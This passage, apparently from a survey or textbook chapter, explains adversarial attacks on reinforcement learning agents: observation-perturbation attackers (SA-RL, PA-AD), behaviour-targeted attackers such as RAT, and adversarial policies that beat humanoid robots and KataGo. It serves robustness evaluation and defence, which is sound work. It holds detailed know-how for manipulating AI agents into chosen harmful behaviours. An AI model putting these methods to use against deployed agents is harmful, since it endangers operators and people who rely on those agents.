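The director's problem is much smaller than SA-RL's. In an 18-action game, the director picks either one of 18 targets or a direction with 17 free numbers. For Ant, it chooses 8 numbers instead of the 111 that SA-RL chooses.

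Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, working with an actor that solves its problem exactly, is a strongest attacker within the budget. For agents that act at random, the proof uses the boundary theorem. Some strongest attack lies on the boundary, and in each state the director can specify the direction that leads there. Only one set of reachable probabilities lies furthest out in that direction, so an exact actor must produce it. For deterministic agents, if any allowed observation makes the agent take the target action, the quantity that the actor maximises is positive for that observation, so its maximum is positive too. In both cases the director can reproduce the strongest attack, and it cannot do better because the actor never exceeds the budget.

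### What the program actually computes

The theorem assumes an exact actor, which nobody has for a neural network. The requirement that the change point exactly along d is especially awkward, so Sun and colleagues replace it with a preference. Their actor maximises

$$\big\|\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big\| + \lambda \cos\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; d\big)$$

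The first term favours a large change, and the second favours one in the right direction, since the cosine is 1 when the two directions agree and −1 when they are opposite. The weight λ sets the balance between the terms. Its exact value seems to matter little, since the standard Ant agent's return stayed between −2,597 and −2,239 as Sun and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 5.

Against ordinary agents, the actor takes a single FGSM step, which is a crude search, but ordinary Atari agents are easy to manipulate. Sun and colleagues attacked a Pong agent and an image classifier of similar design, using 100 gradient steps and a pixel budget of 0.005. They made the agent take a randomly chosen target action in 100 per cent of attempts, but made the classifier output a randomly chosen target label in only 15 per cent. They attribute the difference to training. A classifier learns to score the correct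 label well above the others, while a deep Q-network learns only to estimate each action's value accurately, and two actions may have nearly the same value.

The robot experiments depart further from the theory. The boundary theorem depends on mixing the probabilities of separate actions, but a torque halfway between two others is not a mixture of them, and a moderate torque may be the most harmful one. The version with a target torque allows for this, since the director can choose any torque. But Andam and colleagues report that the original robot attack used the relaxed objective above, which favours large changes. In Sun and colleagues' test of λ, the Ant and Walker returns at λ = 1 are exactly the same as in their main results, which supports this. The optimality theorem therefore probably doesn't cover the attack that produced their robot results.

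### Results against ordinary agents

On Atari, PA-AD produced the lowest average score in all 13 combinations of game and agent, seven of which are shown in the table. The actor-critic agents in the last three rows sample their actions from a probability distribution, while the deep Q-networks are deterministic.

| Game and agent | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | Best one-step attack | PA-AD |
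|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, deep Q-network | 21 | 21 | 20 | −14 | −21 |
| Boxing, deep Q-network | 96 | 95 | 94 | 52 | 19 |
| RoadRunner, deep Q-network | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Seaquest, deep Q-network | 10,650 | 8,177 | 8,152 | 2,337 | 2,304 |
| Pong, actor-critic | 20 | 20 | 20 | −11 | −13 |
| Breakout, actor-critic | 356 | 355 | 353 | 74 | 44 |
| Alien, actor-critic | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,661 | 940 | 507 |

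The first row used the budget of 0.0002 discussed earlier. SA-RL had the same budget and the same number of training frames, so it failed because the search was difficult, not because the agent was robust. PA-AD's lead over the one-step attacks varies. On Seaquest, a one-step attack hurt the deep Q-network at least as much as PA-AD did, within sampling error.

PA-AD has advantages beyond its smaller search space. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the agent observes just two numbers. PA-AD reduced a deep Q-network's return to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200, while SA-RL reduced it only to −128 in the same number of training steps. According to Sun and colleagues, rewards in this task give little indication of whether an attack is working, so a search that considers only the largest pushes wastes fewer attempts.

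PA-AD also starts out stronger than SA-RL, which at first does no better than random noise. PA-AD's actor changes the agent's actions substantially from the first step, so even with an untrained director it does about as much damage as the maximal action difference attack. This makes PA-AD easier to tune. Sun and colleagues tried 216 training settings for each method on Walker. About a fifth of the PA-AD settings brought the return below 2,000. Only one SA-RL setting brought it to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. PA-AD also trained somewhat faster, taking 3.8 hours per Ant attacker compared with 4.9 for SA-RL.

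### Agents that had looked robust

The most important results are for agents that earlier researchers had trained to resist attack. The table lists each agent's return under SA-RL, then under PA-AD. SA-PPO is the method that penalises changes of action during training. The ATLA-PPO agent has a memory, was trained with the same penalty, and took turns training with an SA-RL attacker. PA-ATLA-PPO took turns training with a PA-AD attacker.

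| Agent | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 636 / 160 | 1,086 / 804 | −660 / −356 | −872 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 / 856 | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,028 / 2,512 | 2,511 / −1,296 |
| ATLA-PPO | 1,772 / 1,232 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 3,765 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 1,529 / 2,521 | 3,450 / 2,248 | 4,872 / 3,840 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

The ATLA-PPO agent on Ant had a return of 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under the strongest attacker known at the time, so it appeared to keep 70 per cent of its performance. Under PA-AD, the same agent kept 4 per cent with the same attack budget.

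PA-AD also changed the comparison between agents. Under SA-RL, ATLA-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO are practically tied on Ant, with returns of 3,765 and 3,694. Under PA-AD, they are almost 2,800 points apart. Some of that gap is expected, since PA-ATLA-PPO had trained against PA-AD and ATLA-PPO had not. Still, each of the earlier defences kept a higher return under PA-AD than the standard agent did on every task.

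The results on Atari were more mixed. Sun and colleagues tested RADIAL's deep Q-network on RoadRunner with a budget of three grey levels and gave every attack 30 gradient steps. The agent scored 39,102 without an attack, 9,808 under the best of the one-step attacks and 1,366 under PA-AD. But at the same budget, the score of a RADIAL agent trained with an actor-critic algorithm dropped only from 30,854 to 29,768.

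A deep Q-network from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 work scored 1,237 on BankHeist both with and without PA-AD, at a budget of one grey level. Zhang and colleagues had proved that, for more than 98 per cent of the game's frames, no change within the budget could alter the agent's action. This is independent evidence that few effective attacks existed. These agents had an easier task than those in the previous table, because they received single frames and some had fewer actions to choose from.

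### Where SA-RL does more damage

The robot table contains the two exceptions mentioned earlier, the standard HalfCheetah agent and the PA-ATLA-PPO agent on Hopper. Chance probably doesn't explain them, since the gaps are about 6 and 16 standard errors.

Sun and colleagues call both methods' formulations optimal, meaning that a perfect solution to the attacker's problem is a strongest attacker. If one method leaves the agent with a higher return than the other does, it has therefore not found a strongest attacker. On Hopper, the agent's return under the PA-AD attack was at least 992 points higher than it would be under a strongest attacker, subject to sampling error.

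PA-AD can fail in either of its parts. The director is a reinforcement learning agent, so it may settle on a poor plan. The actor takes one gradient step towards a relaxed objective, so it may miss the observation that would carry out a good plan. SA-RL avoids the second problem because it has no actor, and its larger search is still manageable with 11 or 17 inputs. Sun and colleagues argue that exploration is usually the bigger obstacle, which would explain why PA-AD does so much better on Ant and on images. On Hopper, SA-RL may also have an advantage because PA-ATLA-PPO adapted during training to the kinds of attack that PA-AD tends to find, which would leave other weaknesses for SA-RL to exploit.

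Later tests make SA-RL look stronger than Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) attacked 40 agents, ten on each of the same four robots. They trained both kinds of attacker with PPO and again with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. With the better version of each attack, SA-RL left 24 of the 40 agents with a lower return than PA-AD did. SA-RL did more damage to 17 of the 20 Hopper and HalfCheetah agents, including the standard HalfCheetah agent and the PA-ATLA-PPO agent on Hopper. PA-AD did more damage to 13 of the 20 Walker and Ant agents. Many of the differences are small, and with 20 episodes per test some are surely due to chance. The number of inputs can't fully explain the pattern, because HalfCheetah and Walker both have 17 inputs and six torques.

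The choice of learning algorithm sometimes mattered far more than the choice between SA-RL and PA-AD. The table shows three of Nakanishi and colleagues' agents.

| Agent | SA-RL with PPO | SA-RL with SAC | PA-AD with PPO | PA-AD with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, trained with SA-PPO's penalty | 4,101 | 293 | 3,967 | 281 |
| Hopper, standard | 871 | 2,828 | 1,460 | 2,683 |
| Ant, trained with WocaR-PPO | 1,526 | 2,847 | 896 | −637 |

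The Walker agent scored 4,323 without an attack. An evaluator who had trained both kinds of attacker with PPO, as Sun and colleagues did, would have found that the attacks barely lowered its score. On Hopper, using only SAC would have misled the evaluator. A theorem about the best possible director does not help an evaluator choose between PPO and SAC.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists PA-AD, SA-RL and Robust Sarsa as three state-of-the-art learned attacks. But when Andam and colleagues ran all three with thousands of attackers per agent, PA-AD was the strongest against only 1 of 18 defended agents, so it is best treated as one strong attack among several.

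### The price of needing the network

Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the agent's network, because the actor computes a gradient through it at every step. Sun and colleagues argue that this requirement makes PA-AD more useful to defenders than to attackers, since developers who test or train their own agent already have its weights.

An attacker without access to the agent's weights could train a substitute agent on the same task, run PA-AD against the substitute, and feed the resulting false observations to the real agent. Sun and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and the optimality theorem does not cover it. These observations stay within the budget, but they push the real agent in the intended direction only if its network responds much like the substitute's.

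Access to the weights doesn't help much if the gradients are misleading, as they were for some of the image classifiers discussed earlier. The actor would then fail to carry out the director's plans, and training the director more would not fix the actor. If the agent's return is low under SA-RL but high under PA-AD, the actor may be the problem. SA-RL fails on images, so there an evaluator can instead give the actor more gradient steps, or replace its gradient step with a random search, and see whether the return falls.

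## Attackers that aim at a chosen behaviour

SA-RL and PA-AD both search for the lowest return. Bai and colleagues object that a low return is a poor measure of harm. Their coin-collecting robot may score the same whether it misses its coins or drives into a bomb, so minimising the score does not favour the bomb. They add that a real attacker rarely knows the reward the agent learned from.

### When a high return rules out harm

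How serious the objection is depends on how much reward the harm costs. Suppose that an episode's return can never exceed M, and can never exceed L if the harmful event happens. If an allowed attacker causes the event with probability p, the agent's expected return is at most pL + (1 − p)M. It is also at least the worst-case return, so

$$p \;\le\; \frac{M - J_{\text{wc}}(\pi)}{M - L}$$

For example, suppose a robot can collect at most 10 coins in an episode, or at most 2 if it hits a bomb. If its worst-case return is 9.2, no allowed attacker can make it hit the bomb in more than 10 per cent of episodes. But if the robot can still collect 10 coins when it hits the bomb, L equals M and the worst-case return doesn't limit p.

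An attack can even raise an agent's return while making it less safe. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) attacks agents that maximise their reward while keeping a separate cost, which measures safety violations, below a limit. In its Car-Run task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or speeding. Without an attack, the agent had a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16. An attacker that tried to maximise the agent's reward raised the reward to 625 and the cost to 184.

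The best safe agent earns the highest reward possible within its safety limit on cost, so an attacker can raise that reward only by making the agent exceed the limit. The maximal action difference attack, by contrast, lowered the reward but mostly failed to raise the cost, perhaps because an agent that performs badly stays away from the risky regions.

Maximising reward is not a reliable way to cause harm either. In Drone-Circle, this attack cut the reward from 707 to 122 but raised the cost only to 20, while a simpler attack raised the cost to 29. Attacking the cost directly missed stronger attacks in Ant-Run, where the attacker that aimed for high cost raised it to 66 and the one that aimed for high reward raised it to 121. Both attackers used a one-step search guided by the unattacked agent's values.

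An evaluator who knows which harm matters can search for it by training a planning attacker as in SA-RL, but with a reward for causing that harm. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* shows that the attacker's problem is still an ordinary MDP when the attacker has its own reward. For a collision, the reward can be 1 when the collision happens and 0 otherwise, but other behaviours are harder to express as a number.

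### Earlier ways to specify the goal

In 2017, Lin and colleagues specified the attacker's goal as a state. Their "enchanting attack" aims to bring an Atari agent to a chosen screen image after H steps. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, uses a video-prediction network to forecast where each would lead, and keeps the 400 that end closest to the target. It then samples new sequences similar to those 400 and repeats the process. Finally, it alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action of the best plan, and it plans again at the next step.

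With H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the forecasts were less accurate. The targets were states that random actions had reached from the same starting point, not states that anyone had judged dangerous. When H was small, the agent might have ended up near some of these states even without an attack.

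*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) describes an attacker that tries to make the agent follow a complete target policy. For each action, the attacker computes one fixed pattern that, when added to almost any image, makes the agent take that action. During play, the target policy picks an action and the attacker adds the matching pattern. The attacker may alter only the newest of the four frames that the agent receives.

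They point out that an attacker can get most of the individual actions right and still fail to produce the intended behaviour. To check the behaviour as a whole, they chose games in which the target policy scores higher than the agent, and measured whether the attacked agent's score rose to match. A low score would have been weaker evidence, since many kinds of bad play produce low scores. *SEBA* (2025), which attacks agents that act on images, uses a narrower test and counts a success whenever one chosen component of the agent's action falls within a target range.

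Other methods train the attacker by reinforcement learning. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) alters the agent's actions and gives the attacker a hand-written reward based on distance from the goal. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) first trains a "deceptive" policy to find the worst behaviour in the environment, then alters observations to make the agent follow it. Bai and colleagues' method, RAT, keeps this two-part design but learns the target behaviour from comparisons, so nobody has to write a reward or supply a finished policy.

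### How RAT trains an attacker

RAT starts with pairs of short clips, each 50 steps long. A person marks which clip comes closer to the wanted behaviour, or calls it a tie. A network r̂, the reward model, then learns to give each step a score that explains these choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability that the person prefers clip σ⁰ to clip σ¹ is

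$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts r̂ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A second network, the intention policy, learns to maximise r̂ with SAC. It controls the robot directly, without a victim or an attack budget, so it can learn the wanted behaviour like any other task.

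The attacker then learns to make the frozen agent act like the intention policy. With π_int for the intention policy, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[h(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))\,\|\,\pi_{\text{int}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence is large when the attacked agent is likely to take actions that the intention policy would almost never take. The weight h(s) determines how much a mismatch in state s matters. A small error may be harmless while the arm is moving through empty space but ruin the plan while the arm is reaching for a handle.

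An outer loop learns these weights. RAT computes how one gradient step would change the attacker, and evaluates the changed attacker with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu \log \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here Q is the intention policy's action value under the learned reward. The first term, with a small weight μ, favours some randomness. Lower values of this quantity are better, so RAT gives a state more weight if the step computed from that state also lowers it.

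RAT also mixes its training data: in each episode, the attacked agent acts up to a random step and the intention policy acts for the rest. The attacker therefore trains on states it can already reach and on later states that a successful attack would pass through. All of these parts train at the same time, with new comparisons every 5,000 steps.

Bai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gradients in both loops shrink to zero, so training settles, but it could settle on a weak attacker. Copying the intention policy also differs from finding the strongest attacker, because the intention policy may rely on movements that no allowed observation would make the agent perform. The attacker might be able to reach the same goal another way, but the loss penalises it for doing so. The outer loop can only partly correct this, because it changes how much each state counts but not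 which actions the attacker tries to match.

### Results on a robot arm

The main tests use Meta-world, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Bai and colleagues trained one agent for each of eight tasks, such as locking a door, then tried to make each agent move the task's object to a chosen place far from the proper target. An attack succeeds if the object ends up within 5 centimetres of that place. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is for an SA-RL attacker that received the true reward for this goal instead of one learned from comparisons.

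| Task | RAT | SA-RL, same labels | PA-AD, same labels | SA-RL, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 87 | 39.5 | 3.5 | 76.5 |
| Door Unlock | 97 | 0.6 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Window Open | 72.5 | 8 | 0 | 30 |
| Window Close | 72.5 | 23.5 | 0.5 | 99 |
| Drawer Open | 97.5 | 26 | 0 | 100 |
| Drawer Close | 76 | 4 | 0 | 57.5 |
| Faucet Open | 84 | 0 | 2.5 | 63.5 |
| Faucet Close | 91 | 4.5 | 0 | 66.5 |

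Random noise never succeeded, so the size of the budget alone does not explain RAT's results. RAT did far better than SA-RL on every task when both used the same labels. With the true reward, SA-RL's average success rate rose from 13 to 63 per cent, and it beat RAT on Window Close and, narrowly, on Drawer Open. RAT's standard deviation on Window Close was 40 percentage points, which suggests that some of its attackers nearly always succeeded and others seldom did. An evaluator should therefore train several attackers and keep the best.

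PA-AD did no better with the true reward. Its version for robots favours large changes to the agent's action, which may be enough to topple a walking robot but are poorly suited to placing an object precisely.

In a second set of tests, the attacker had to make each agent do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window it had learned to open. RAT had the highest success rate on all eight tasks, between 77.5 and 99 per cent. On five of them, no other attack exceeded 17 per cent, even with the true reward. The gap was smallest on Drawer Close, where RAT reached 92 per cent and PA-AD with the true reward reached 88.5.

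Removing parts of RAT shows where its advantage comes from. These are success rates in per cent over five runs.

| Task | Full RAT | Without learned weights | Without mixed data | Without intention policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open, other place | 99.1 | 91.3 | 68.0 | 21.7 |
| Drawer Close, other place | 80.9 | 70.2 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Faucet Open, opposite | 84.4 | 89.8 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Faucet Close, opposite | 95.1 | 94.1 | 59.1 | 13.0 |

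Without the intention policy, success rates fall to about the level of SA-RL with the same labels. SA-RL has to find the target behaviour by trial and error through an agent that has learned to do something else, while the intention policy can learn it without going through that agent. The learned weights, which take up much of the paper's theory, help on two of these tasks and make little difference or do slight harm on the other two.

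The comparison with SA-RL favours RAT in some ways. RAT computes gradients through the agent's network, so it needs the weights, while SA-RL needs only the agent's responses. RAT also trains its intention policy with SAC, whereas the SA-RL attackers used PPO with one published set of settings. SA-RL depends heavily on its settings and learning algorithm, so a well-tuned SA-RL attacker might do better than it does in the table.

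The attacker's budget is 0.1 in the infinity norm, and Meta-world gives positions in metres. If the budget applies to the raw observations, as the paper's formula suggests, the attacker can shift each reported coordinate by up to 10 centimetres. That is twice the distance that separates a success from a failure in the first set of tests. A shift of that size is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the perturbations as "imperceptible".

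### How many comparisons it takes

More comparisons made RAT both stronger and more consistent.

| Labels | Drawer Open, other place | Faucet Close, opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | 69.7 |
| 3,000 | 65.7 | 79.0 |
| 5,000 | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| 7,000 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
| 9,000 | 97.0 | – |

On Drawer Open, tripling the number of labels raised the success rate by 31 percentage points and reduced its standard deviation from 37 points to 7. SA-RL's success rate did not improve steadily over the same range and never exceeded 28 per cent.

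In these arm experiments, the labels came from a program that compared clips using the true reward of the attacker's goal and never made a mistake. The results therefore show that RAT can recover a goal from perfect comparisons, but not how well it would work with labels from people who hesitate, disagree or misjudge a clip. At ten seconds per comparison, people would also need 25 hours to provide 9,000 labels, and each new goal would need new labels.

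*Behavior-Targeted Attack on Reinforcement Learning with Limited Access to Victim's Policy* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2024) uses demonstrations instead of comparisons. The attacker learns by imitating recorded examples of the target behaviour and does not need the agent's weights. This suits an evaluator who can produce the behaviour but can't easily describe it, though for some harms a demonstration may be harder to make than a comparison.

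### Sequence models and robust training

Bai and colleagues also attacked two Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recordings and predict each action from the preceding sequence of states, actions and returns. They made a HalfCheetah agent run backwards and hold a push-up position, and a Walker agent balance on one foot and make dance-like movements. They present image sequences but no success rates, which shows that these behaviours are possible but not how reliably RAT produces them. SA-RL had already made a HalfCheetah agent run backwards just by minimising its return. The push-up is better evidence for targeted attacks, because minimising return wouldn't particularly favour that position.

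The paper also uses RAT to train more robust agents. RAT-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training a RAT attacker. RAT-WocaR estimates how badly the agent could do and trains it to do better, without a separate attacker. The table gives the lowest average return under RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL for these agents and for two earlier kinds of agent.

| Task | ATLA-PPO | PA-ATLA | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR |
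|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 469 | 483 | 503 | 520 |
| Door Unlock | 377 | 381 | 477 | 506 |
| Faucet Open | 495 | 373 | 442 | 1,223 |
| Faucet Close | 426 | 371 | 570 | 1,369 |

RAT-WocaR comes first on every task, by a wide margin on the two faucet tasks and by very little on Door Lock. The returns don't support Bai and colleagues' other conclusion, that RAT is the stronger attack on robust agents. RAT left the lowest return in only 5 of the 16 combinations of task and agent, while SA-RL did so in 7. Return is also an odd measure for an attack that aims at a chosen behaviour. A test of whether robust training protects against targeted attacks would report how often the attacker still reaches its goal.

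Yamabe and colleagues propose a defence against such attackers in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*. Their analysis shows that an agent's sensitivity to altered observations matters most early in an episode, when a change in the agent's behaviour can affect everything that follows. They therefore penalise this sensitivity during training, most heavily in the early steps.

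### Is RAT universal?

Bai and colleagues call RAT a universal attack because it can induce specific behaviours across many tasks. "Universal" describes the training method, but each attacker it produces is specific to one agent, because its loss is computed through that agent's network, and to one goal, because it imitates one intention policy. An evaluator with five agents and ten goals would have to train 50 attackers.

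*CopyCAT*, by Hussenot and colleagues, comes closer to a single attacker that can induce any chosen behaviour. Once the attacker has computed the patterns for an agent, it can switch to a new target policy without further training. But the method requires that the agent choose from a short list of actions, which rules out robots with continuous torques, and someone still has to supply the target policy.

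No attacker can induce every behaviour under a tight budget, because there are some actions the agent would not take for any allowed observation. RAT induced many of the tested behaviours with high success rates at a budget of 0.1. Bai and colleagues found that all the attacks were less successful with smaller budgets.

### Choosing the goals

For an evaluator, the main gain is a result that people can act on. "An attacker can make this arm unlock the door in 97 per cent of episodes" tells an operator more than a drop in return does. The measure keeps the logic of the worst case, with a maximum in place of the minimum. For a harmful outcome g, it is

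$$S_g(\pi) = \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} \Pr(g \text{ occurs under } \pi \circ \nu)$$

As with attacks on the return, a weak attacker makes the agent look safer than it is. On Door Unlock, PA-AD never moved the object to the chosen place, so an evaluator who used only PA-AD would have reported an attack success rate of zero. RAT succeeded 97 per cent of the time within the same budget.

Comparisons are worth collecting only when the goal is hard to write down. A program can detect a collision or measure an object's position, so an evaluator can train the attacker directly on that signal. All of the arm experiments had goals that a program could measure, and SA-RL with the true reward was sometimes the best attack.

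Testing against a list of goals can also miss failures, because the evaluator has to think of each harm in advance. An agent that resists every attack on the list may still fail in some other way. An attacker that minimises the return needs no such list, so it can find failures the evaluator did not think of, such as a robot running backwards.

Testing the goals separately can also understate the combined risk. An attacker that will settle for any harm on the list can wait to see which one comes within reach. If S_any is its highest possible success rate, then

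$$\max_g S_g(\pi) \;\le\; S_{\text{any}}(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_g S_g(\pi)$$

If three harms each occur at a rate of 10 per cent, the rate at which at least one occurs could be from 10 to 30 per cent. To narrow this range, the evaluator can train one more attacker that is rewarded whenever any of the three occurs.

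## Attackers that are other players

Most of the attackers described so far change the numbers that reach the agent's network. Another driver or an opponent in a game can affect those numbers only through its own actions. For example, a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping off the kerb, but not by adding noise to chosen pixels. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers of this kind, which share a world with the agent and can take only the actions open to any other player. An adversarial policy is the behaviour that such an attacker learns.

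### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. Learning to play is hard when the opponent is also learning, because a tactic that works today may fail tomorrow. Freezing the agent under test removes this difficulty. Its policy π then reacts to each state with fixed probabilities, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. If a is the attacker's action and b the agent's, the attacker faces the transition probabilities

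$$P_{\pi}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The attacker faces an ordinary single-player MDP, as in SA-RL, but its actions are legal moves instead of false observations. It needs to play against the agent many times but doesn't need access to the agent's weights.

The policy that does best against the frozen agent is called a best response. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it is also the strongest attacker. Write u(α, π) for the expected payoff of attacker α, and v for the payoff that the attacker would get if both sides played perfectly. The agent's exploitability is

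$$\max_{\alpha} u(\alpha, \pi) - v$$

An agent playing rock-paper-scissors might choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Attacker's choice | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

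The best response is always to play paper. Perfect play by both sides gives an average of 0, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25 per round. An agent that picks all three equally often has an exploitability of 0. But against opponents who always choose scissors, the first agent averages 0.25 per round and the second averages 0, so a tournament full of them would rank the exploitable agent higher.

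Calculating exploitability exactly requires going through every possible course of play, which is infeasible in a game like Go, with about 10¹⁷² positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an approximate best response with search and reinforcement learning, and use its score to estimate exploitability. Their estimate converged to the exact value in small games, but in large games it is a lower bound because a better attacker might exist.

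*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Attackers trained against an early version of Solly earned about 1 unit per round. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Against later versions they earned only about 0.25, so Solly had become harder for this learning method to exploit.

### Humanoids that win without standing up

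Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that earlier researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. In one contest, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The robots had trained for at least 680 million steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, and received a reward only at the end of each contest.

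The ordinary blocker beat the runner in 47 per cent of contests, while the trained attacker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Blockers that moved at random, or did not move at all, won less than 1 per cent of the time, so an unfamiliar opponent is not enough to confuse the runner. To test whether the runner was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues masked its view by replacing the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table gives the blocker's win rate in per cent.

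| Runner | Ordinary blocker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal view | 47 | 86 |
| Masked view | 78 | 1 |

Masking made the runner worse against an ordinary opponent but almost immune to the attacker. The attacker therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes, much as an observation attack does, although it does so with its own body.

They also recorded the activations inside the runner's network, meaning the outputs of its internal units, and fitted a statistical model to the activations an ordinary opponent produced. Under this model, the activations the attacker produced were the least probable. But a randomly moving opponent produced activations that were only slightly more probable, and it hardly ever won. Unusual activations therefore don't explain the falls by themselves, and the attacker had to find unusual observations that also led to bad actions.

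The attack was weaker in sumo, where a humanoid loses as soon as it falls and so cannot lie down. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One opponent fell over in 88 per cent of contests while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of contests, less than the best ordinary opponents did. The attacker did much worse with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer joint positions, 15 instead of 24. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so this may not be the only cause.

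Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass to about 10 per cent. A new attacker trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first one had. It used a different method, lying flat to trip the runner. This suggests that the extra training had fixed the original confusion but not the runner's general weakness.

### Beating KataGo

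These robots were not very capable, so their failures might have reflected poor training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures an opposing group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

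The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights or gradients. Its own network was much smaller and started from random weights. Training worked as follows:

1. The attacker plays a game against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. Before each move it searches ahead. At its own turns the search follows its own network, and at KataGo's turns it samples moves from KataGo's network.
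3. The program stores only the attacker's turns and uses them to train the attacker's network.
4. When the attacker wins often enough, the program replaces KataGo with a later version or lets it search more.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5 per cent just before losing. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passes, the attacker won none of 1,000 games.

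Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with the rule in place. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is usually over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent. That figure comes from 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58 to 84 per cent.

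Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo by the original estimate, and 10 per cent by a later one. An earlier version, trained with about half as much compute as this attacker, won 94 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. By comparison, Timbers and colleagues' attacker won 90 per cent of games against DeepMind's self-play program AlphaZero when AlphaZero played without search, and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits.

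Both of Wang and colleagues' attackers beat KataGo but lose to amateur players, whom KataGo beats. The attackers' wins are therefore evidence of a specific weakness in KataGo, whereas wins by a stronger Go program would not be.

### Other programs and human players

The ring attacker also beat programs it had never trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker's search still modelled its opponent as KataGo, so these rates probably understate how vulnerable the other programs are.

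People could use the method more reliably. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a strong KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won even after giving the KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

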